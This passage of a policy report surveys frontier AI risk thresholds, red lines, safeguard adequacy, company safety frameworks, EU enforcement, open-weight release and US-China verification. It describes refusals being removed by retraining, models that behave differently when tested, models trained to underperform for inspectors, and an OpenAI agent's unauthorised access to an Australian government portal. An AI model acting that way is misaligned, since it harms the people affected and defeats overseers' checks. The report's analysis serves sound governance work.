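| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic's upper biological threshold | Consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 |

Anthropic generally reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers the legal definitions in separate documents. An attack that kills 60 people can therefore count as a catastrophic risk in one of the company's documents but not in another. A government that relied on companies' own thresholds could miss attacks that its law already counts as catastrophes.

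The laws count only single incidents, so 5,000 separate attacks costing $1 million each would do $5 billion of damage without meeting the definition. They also don't specify how probable a harm must be. Nearly any capable model has some chance of contributing to 50 deaths, so a developer can use the definition to decide which harms to assess but not when to stop. SB 53 leaves that decision to each developer's own framework, and penalises a developer for breaking its framework rather than for exceeding a limit shared with others.

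### The case for and against red lines

A red line applies regardless of the safeguards in place, so no one has to weigh probabilities. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the international bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some dangers as intolerable rather than as risks to manage. The EU AI Act already prohibits certain uses of AI in this way.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed five red lines for AI systems, which Schuett and colleagues summarise. No system should:

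- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

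The list shows that scientists from rival countries can agree on what to fear most. Red lines are also useful when nobody can estimate risks well, because a government can prohibit a system capable of carrying out an attack without knowing whether the chance of one is 2% or 3%. The experts in the 2024 survey seemed to accept this reasoning. They were neutral about automatically blocking a system that exceeds a risk threshold but clearly supported pausing development and deployment when a system crosses a red line (1.27).

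Red lines have the same wording problems as other thresholds, since someone still has to decide what "substantially" or "unduly" means. A mistake would be more serious, however, because it would lead to a ban instead of extra safeguards. It is also hard to prohibit an ability that has good uses, such as hacking skills that help defenders too.

GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit flaws in many well-protected systems on its own, so on a strict reading it may already be past the red line on cyberattacks. OpenAI treated this ability as a reason for stronger safeguards and released the model. That decision is defensible if you believe the safeguards will hold, but people who expect them to fail eventually, or expect someone to steal the model, have reason to want a red line. A ban on harmful use avoids part of this problem because it leaves defenders free to use the same ability. But it depends on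 catching people who break it, which may be too late for a biological attack.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign statement published in 2025, nevertheless urged governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and large-scale manipulation, among other dangers, but left governments to choose the red lines. This helped people with different worries to support it, though it postponed the hardest part of the work.

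CeSIA, which helped lead the campaign, also contributed to the attempt to harmonise developers' thresholds. One of the four researchers on that paper works there, and another member of the organisation had the original idea. Their results suggest that governments could start with a common test for cyberattacks fairly soon and agree on a common measure of the speed of AI progress not long after. Governments do not yet have the evidence to set a numerical limit on biological risk. In early December 2026, less than a month before the campaign's deadline, they had not agreed on any international red line for frontier AI.

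## Which safeguards are adequate, and who decides?

A model's risk depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, and released the model with extra safeguards. If OpenAI had put the model's parameters online instead, anyone could have downloaded them and run the model without most of those safeguards. Many more people could then have misused the same ability.

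Two governments could therefore agree on a capability threshold and still disagree about a model that crosses it, because one trusts the safeguards and the other does not. To settle the matter, they would have to agree on what the developer must show:

1. the safeguard exists and covers the version of the model that people use;
2. it withstands determined misuse by people with realistic skills, time and money;
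3. the residual risk is below a limit stated in advance.

A good test result may not show whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. Someone who tries once has a 1% chance of getting past it, but someone who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If the developer also monitors use and closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to just under 10%. Because the same filter gives such different protection in the two cases, a government has to judge a developer's safeguards together.

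It also has to compare the result with a limit. In the previous section's invented example, a model added $250 million a year to the damage from cyberattacks and the limit was $150 million, so safeguards would have to prevent at least 40% of the added damage. A filter that blocks 99% of requests in a test might not achieve that, because the few criminals who persist may cause most of the damage.

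### What the main safeguards can do

Most safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model.

| Safeguard | How it lowers the risk | Does it still work on a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The model never learns some dangerous material | Largely |
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | Only until someone retrains the model |
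| Filters on requests and answers | Separate software blocks dangerous text | Only if the user chooses to run them |
| Monitoring | The developer spots misuse and closes accounts | No |
| Restricted access | Only approved people can use the model | No |
| Protection of the parameters | Security measures prevent theft | No, because the parameters are already public |
| Shutdown or recall | The developer stops the model running | No |

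Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small amount of further training can often remove an open-weight model's refusals, and that the usual tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. Their paper comes from Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so these findings are endorsed by a company that itself releases open-weight models.

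In recent studies, models trained on filtered data resisted later harmful training far more strongly than models given safeguards afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, and researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities.

Monitoring depends on the developer being able to tell what a model is doing. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

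Restricted access reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but nobody has measured how much it reduces harm. Anterola and colleagues had to assume this figure for each kind of release when they estimated the damage from cyberattacks, and they describe it as the part of their calculation with the weakest evidence.

Developers can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity to protect a model's parameters, so they tend to describe these measures in more detail than other safeguards. Amazon devotes nearly three pages of its safety framework to them, names its encryption standards and uses mathematical methods to verify some of its protections. xAI says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards".

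The signatories of the Paris Call promised shutdown provisions in November 2026, but there is less information for judging whether these are adequate. NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. A drill can show that staff know what to do, but not that they will notice a problem in time or be willing to switch off a profitable product.

### What companies' frameworks commit them to

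Companies' safety frameworks are supposed to connect these safeguards to the capabilities that make them necessary. The most detailed comparison of these frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 by SaferAI, a civil-society organisation that works on AI risk management. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. A company received 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard.

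Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Highest company score | Median | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
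| Treating risks, including safeguards | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy banks and nuclear operators by appointing risk officers, risk committees and internal auditors. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Even the companies' best practices combined are weak on analysing risks, possibly because suitable methods do not exist yet.

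The results are poor on all three parts of the adequacy test. Many companies list safeguards without saying which apply at each capability level. None sets a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaking, and none shows in advance that its safeguards would keep the residual risk within a stated limit.

#### Discretion and comparison with competitors

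Stelling and colleagues object to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which companies often use for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development. An outsider cannot predict what a company will do under such a promise, or show afterwards that the company broke it. Nobody knows which safeguards will work best on future models, so it is reasonable for companies to keep their choice open, but they could still commit to the result those safeguards must achieve.

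They also object to companies judging risk relative to their competitors. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little risk. In that case, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

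If every company judges its model only by the danger it adds to what already exists, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. A second company can say that its model adds little danger, and a third can then point to both. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has replied that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage while others carry on. That is a fair point about a company acting alone, but a poor reason for governments to adopt the same approach, because the public faces the total risk from all models and governments can impose a limit on every company at once.

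#### How much the scores can tell

The scores measure what companies have written, so a company would score well for detailed promises it breaks and badly for strong safeguards its framework describes only briefly. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

The criteria also test only whether a commitment exists, so a company can earn credit for a threshold that is far too high. The scoring involves judgement, although the researchers checked one another's scores and published their reasons for all 780 scores. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, but it is still a reason for caution.

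The 54% figure also needs careful interpretation. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that led in model capabilities. Companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them.

#### Later revisions

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points. In February 2025, xAI had said it would have outsiders test its safeguards. By August it was saying only that it "may" give outside testers or governments fuller versions of its publications. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft, after Grok 4 had exceeded the ones for cyberattacks.

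Google DeepMind replaced the names of the councils that reviewed its decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". It also began allowing comparisons with competitors' models when justifying a release. Neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the changes reflected new knowledge or lower standards.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. It explained its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues welcomed as more transparent. Anthropic's score of 34% applies only to the earlier policy.

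### Safety cases

A developer can bring its evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that developers of frontier models can use:

- **Inability:** the model cannot do the dangerous thing.
- **Control:** the model might be able to do it, but the safeguards prevent harm.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to attempt it.

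For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, an inability argument would rest on tests showing that the model gives novices no useful help. If it does help them, the developer needs a control argument, with evidence that filters stop dangerous answers, monitoring catches people who keep trying, and thieves cannot steal the parameters. An alignment argument would add little here, because the danger comes from the user. It matters more for an agent that might evade its operators.

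Developers are losing the easiest safety argument to make, that a model is incapable of causing serious harm. Once GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI could no longer use that argument for them, so its case for release had to depend on safeguards. Arguments that a model is aligned are hard to support because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were the weakest part of companies' plans for treating risk, with a median score of 6%.

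A safety case makes it easier to find the weak point in a developer's reasoning. If the case relies on monitoring to catch most misuse, a reviewer can ask for evidence that it does and work out what follows if it doesn't. But the developer writes the case and chooses much of the evidence, so its value depends heavily on whether a competent outsider can challenge it. Google DeepMind's framework used to say the company would update its safety cases through adversarial testing and new threat models. It now says the company may update them if monitoring after release makes this necessary.

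### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European rules come closest to making developers justify their safeguards to a public authority. The *Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It comes from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. Companies that do not sign must still meet the duties in another way.

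For each major risk, a signatory defines measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one its model has not reached. It explains which safeguards it would need at each level and why the remaining risk would be acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed some of its abilities, or someone gets round the safeguards.

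If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has made the risk acceptable. It may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Safeguards must be robust enough against deliberate attack for the way the signatory releases the model, so a model's refusals may be adequate when access is monitored but inadequate when users can download the model.

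Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory to the Code sends the AI Office a report much like a safety case. It explains in detail why the risk is acceptable, what conditions would invalidate that reasoning, and what limitations the safeguards have. Signatories must also record how and why they change their frameworks, which addresses one of SaferAI's complaints.

The Code's biggest weakness is that companies still choose what counts as acceptable risk. They must estimate probability and severity, but they may express the estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Two companies could give the same model different ratings, and the Code sets no common limit for judging which is right.

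#### Assessment by outsiders

Signatories must give independent evaluators adequate free access to a model after its release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable. The evaluators can test both the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, and compare them to see how much difference the safeguards make. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

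The company's pre-release report must also describe what access outside evaluators had and whether their findings influenced the decision to proceed. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts about such checks. Between 62% and 87% agreed, depending on the kind of risk, that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it, and 98% thought these audits technically feasible. The survey did not measure what audits have prevented.

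An audit can also be too narrow. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to have outside reviews roughly once a year, but these would check only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked.

#### Enforcement in late 2026

In August 2026, the Commission gained enforcement powers, including the power to order corrective measures and to remove a model from the market. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their duties.

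Uuk reports that the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, how these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. In an open letter in November, three civil-society groups and their supporters urged European leaders to follow up such requests with the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked for the means to check claims about compute and test results.

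The AI Office may not have enough people for this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The independent experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

More staff would not solve every problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the EU AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, because companies still partly decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. Lena proposes a public classification of these decisions, under which companies would have to disclose what they decided but would remain free to choose. This would help regulators compare companies and see where a common standard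 is missing.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, where they might learn of problems sooner. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the European Parliament's Brando Benifei complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Open-weight release is the hardest case for any common standard because it cannot be undone.

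Supporters of releasing model weights openly have strong arguments. Researchers can examine an open-weight model directly, and some safety research is impossible without that access. Hospitals and public bodies can run the model on their own computers and keep sensitive data there. Developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and countries without a leading AI company depend less on foreign suppliers. Security teams can run it on their own systems to find flaws.

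Opponents reply that criminals get the same freedom. The developer cannot see what they do, close their accounts or make them install a fix. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models need expensive hardware and technical skill, which limits who can misuse them at first. But a well-equipped group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for others to use.

#### How much does one more release add?

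Much of the disagreement concerns marginal risk, the harm people could do with a released model beyond what they could already do with other tools. If an equally capable model is already available to download, withholding another one protects nobody and loses the benefits of releasing it.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI compared it with its best closed model. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the open model scored only 1.2 percentage points lower on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. Other leading open-weight models did about as well. Supporters of the release can conclude that it added little, while opponents can conclude that knowledge close to the best available was already beyond anyone's control.

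Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each release raised the risk by 5% over the previous level, 15 releases would slightly more than double it (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), even though each one looked minor when its developer decided to release it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers review the cumulative effect from time to time. But a developer can review only its own decisions, so somebody else would have to keep track of decisions across all developers.

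Under the EU Code, signatories do not have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it means that one company's open release can end another company's security duties.

#### A stricter threshold for the same ability

Tse and colleagues propose that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Developers should assess what a skilled and well-funded group could make the model do after altering it, instead of how it behaves on the day of release. They would then place it in one of three zones:

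- **green:** the risk is acceptable even from altered versions, and the developer can publish the parameters;
- **yellow:** the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages;
- **red:** the developer suspends the release.

This is a considerable concession from Z.ai, and it gives the two sides something to negotiate about. But the paper does not say how much lower the threshold should be. It also leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is debatable, because no developer could shut down every copy of a dangerous agent after people had downloaded it.

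The zones also depend on how well a society can withstand misuse, for example through good cybersecurity and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one country and too dangerous in another. But a developer cannot confine a downloadable model to countries with good defences. Releasing it exposes the least prepared countries to a risk that someone else chose for them, while withholding it denies the best prepared countries a model they could have used safely.

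*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies safer open-weight models as an area of mutual interest, because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. Better safeguards would narrow the dispute. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports progress in making models resist small amounts of harmful training, but reliable defences for open-weight models are still less studied than those for closed models. Until these defences improve, the most dependable safeguard for a dangerous model is not to publish it. American and British government bodies have recognised restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

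### Who decided in 2026?

The developers decided which safeguards were adequate. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. According to UN Today, the company gave access to around 40 technology firms and selected institutions, without a government mandate or international oversight. In June, under conditions it had also chosen itself, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

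Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3. Approved security partners tested the model first, and then more people gained access through the company's servers. Z.ai published the parameters only after completing its safety evaluations. OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

These decisions are evidence that companies will sometimes delay a product or give up revenue for safety. They also let defenders fix some weaknesses before more people could exploit them. A government rule might have taken longer and produced a worse result, especially if officials knew less about the model than its developer did.

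A cautious decision by one company does not bind other companies. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's leadership has the final say, including on "accepting residual risks", although its board can reverse a decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy. A change of management or a more aggressive competitor could lead to a different decision about the same safeguards.

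The effect is also temporary, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in hacking ability. A company that withholds its strongest model can give defenders time only until another developer publishes a comparable one.

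## Why have states not agreed on common limits?

Governments have left companies to decide which models are safe enough to release, partly because a common limit is technically difficult to set. The two leading AI powers are also rivals, states cannot easily check one another's models, and countries without frontier developers have different interests from those that have them. Because nobody knows exactly when a model becomes dangerous, governments are tempted to leave precautions to others.

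### Rivalry between the United States and China

The US government describes AI as a race. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, and his officials promised to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. That September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that Washington "totally" rejected efforts by international organisations to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Briefly, *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*). He later repeated this position in New Delhi. A year after the UN meeting, Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

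China does not object to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government supported testing AI systems according to their level of risk and keeping them under human control. It also said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. On 24 November 2026, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, urged states to cooperate so that new technologies benefit humanity (People's Daily Online, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026).

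China sounds more favourable to common limits, but its government has not committed to any particular one. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, noted that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for its AI talks with the United States, which left the Americans to shape much of the agenda.

The United States and China have also suspected each other of using safety as a tactic. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a conspiracy to help China. Chinese state-backed media called the same warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

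#### What the two leaders agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November, and a fourth meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Meeting | Agreed on AI | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To start a dialogue between the two governments | What the dialogue should achieve |
| Washington, September | To hold another round of talks by November and create a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents to report, and any limit on models |
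| Shenzhen, November | To keep humans involved in major military decisions, and to have "minimum guardrails" | What the guardrails would be |

The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the Beijing agreement on 19 May (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Chinese and US officials held the first session as part of their regular trade talks, just before Xi's visit to Washington (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

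The official American and Chinese accounts of the Washington meeting are nearly identical, but they use different terms for AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces a channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two agreements but uses "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter if the governments ever write down a limit, because most specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Depending on which meaning is used, a promise about superintelligence could cover all AI or none of today's models.

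The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced no specific new AI developments (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). The incident channel was a modest advance, but Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By 17 November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

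After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This is the nearest the two governments have come to a shared red line. It goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it restricts how armed forces use AI, not which models developers can build, and the two sides would have to agree on what makes an operation "major".

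Trump said that he and Xi favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what those would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day, he told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI's security risks (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

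Three days earlier, the US government had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Officials who believe this would see any limit that slows American developers as dangerous. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

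### Minimum limits and conditional promises

One remedy is for rivals to agree only on limits that both already want. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed this to the Security Council in September, giving the example of a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Every government could probably support such a ban, but the Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited states from developing these weapons since 1975, and it has no inspectors. A new ban would add little unless it specified what a developer must do with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

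Governments could instead adopt common minimum thresholds, like those researchers have derived from companies' own policies, but these would affect the United States and China unequally. When OpenAI first placed a model at its Critical level for cyberattacks, Chinese developers were several months behind. A limit at that level would immediately restrict American companies, so American officials might see it as favoring China. Chinese officials might see it as a way to keep their country in second place.

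A limit well above the capabilities of both countries' best models would be easier to accept because it wouldn't restrict either side at first. But neither government would know how much it was giving up until its companies reached the limit, so the limit would also be easier to abandon.

Another remedy is a conditional commitment, in which each government promises to hold back as long as the other does. This removes the fear of being the only one to stop, but it works only if each side can detect a breach quickly. Suppose both agree not to train models above a certain size, and that such training takes four months. If one side cheats and the other notices after a month, the other can start its own training and finish a month behind. If the other takes six months to notice, the cheating side will already have had its model for two months, and the other will finish six months behind. A six-month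 lead could be decisive if the new model speeds up AI research.

Some specialists therefore want to start with something smaller than common limits. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel for sharing technical information about malfunctions, loss of control, theft and misuse by private groups. Officials would use it routinely so that it would work in an emergency. They would handle hostile acts by either state separately. The Center for American Progress (2026) also urged the two governments to talk about loss of control despite their distrust of each other, citing recent incidents with AI agents.

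A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other is a sensible place to start. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack, and a prompt explanation could have prevented retaliation. But the channel needs its own threshold for which incidents are serious enough to report, and the country responsible for an incident would have the strongest reason to judge it too minor.

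### What one state can check about another

Distrust would matter less if governments could verify each other's promises, and they can already verify some without permission. A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites and uses a lot of electricity. In the earlier example, training a model with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP took 10,000 chips, which would draw roughly 15 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take more than 300,000 chips and several hundred megawatts, as much as a large town uses.

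A satellite cannot show whether the chips in a data centre are training a new AI model, running an old one for millions of customers or forecasting the weather.

| Question about a rival | Evidence available from outside | What would require access |
|---|---|---|
| Where are its large data centres? | Satellite images, electricity use, construction records | Small or well-disguised sites |
| How many advanced chips does it have? | Sales, customs and factory records | Smuggled chips and secret production |
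| Is it training a large model? | Leaks from staff, unusual patterns of power use | Computer logs and visits to the site |
| What can its newest model do? | Tests of released versions | Tests of unreleased versions |
| Are its safeguards adequate? | Attempts to break those on released versions | Security plans, monitoring records and internal use |

Chip records will become less useful if China relies more on chips from its own factories, because American export records would not cover them. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the American H200 chips they were allowed to buy because China was developing its own.

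Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed a way to check training more directly in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Its main steps are:

1. governments keep track of advanced chips from the factory onwards;
2. each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the parameters of the model it is working on;
3. the developer keeps a record of how it trained each model;
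4. inspectors take the snapshots from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's records, if necessary by repeating part of the training.

The sample need not be large. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a prohibited training run. Inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that every chip is registered, that the snapshots are genuine and that the country cannot choose which chips the inspectors see. These conditions would be hard to meet, especially because existing chips would need new software or hardware.

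Dangerous capabilities are harder to verify than training. A government could show inspectors a weaker version of a model, or one trained to do badly on their tests. If it showed them the best version, they might learn how to attack its networks or copy its companies' methods. Inspectors would also have to bring their own tests, which could reveal what they feared and which weaknesses they knew about. The two sides could run the tests inside a sealed computer that reports only whether the model passed, but each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it.

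Verification also needs someone with the authority to agree to it. Asia Society found that no American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or negotiations with China on reducing risk. If American and Chinese officials agreed on an inspection, it is unclear who in either country could make a company admit the inspectors.

### Proposals for an international body

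OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked organization that inspects nuclear sites. The new body would have authority over AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power.

In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, again called for an international organisation. They wanted it to enable coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work could keep up. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good if it could be done. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* noted that both companies were preparing to go public, which could make caution harder.

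Companies may be asking for a world body partly because it would take years to create and would place no burden on them in the meantime. Even so, only governments can impose the same limit on every company.

#### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France brought the question to the UN Security Council, where one scientist and three company heads made proposals, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

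| Speaker | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, rapid incident reports, and secure channels for sharing threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements, systems for evaluating models and verifying commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control |
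| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did, and wider use of open-source tools |

All four wanted better information about incidents or capabilities. Amodei went furthest on enforcement, because he wanted states to be able to verify one another's commitments. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, but this leaves open who would judge the evidence. Delangue was more worried about imbalances of power between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and everyone else. He warned against basing decisions on frightening stories.

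The five permanent members of the UN Security Council took very different positions on AI, Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. France's foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write rules together within the UN. The British foreign secretary said that people would get the full benefits of AI only if it was regulated. Fu Cong, speaking for China, asked for equal attention to development and security. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative accepted the need for human control of AI but wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

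Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a binding resolution. A mandatory limit would therefore need the support of the United States, which rejects global governance of AI, and of Russia, which wants controls to remain national.

The IAEA is also a less encouraging model than its supporters suggest. Its full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian sites they have volunteered. An AI agency would have to concentrate on the most powerful countries, because the leading developers are there.

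#### Treaties with a limit on compute

Some researchers have gone further and drafted treaties. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global cap on training compute. Countries that joined would ban training any model above the cap, prepare emergency plans and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the ban.

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is an American organisation that fears superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. The draft would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring from 10²² FLOP. Governments would register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

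This cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and Meta used about 38 times the capped amount of compute to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Companies could keep using existing models but could no longer train new ones on that scale. The cap makes sense if the next few generations of models might kill everyone. A government that regards the risk as small would see it as giving up a great deal for little benefit, and no government has proposed anything similar.

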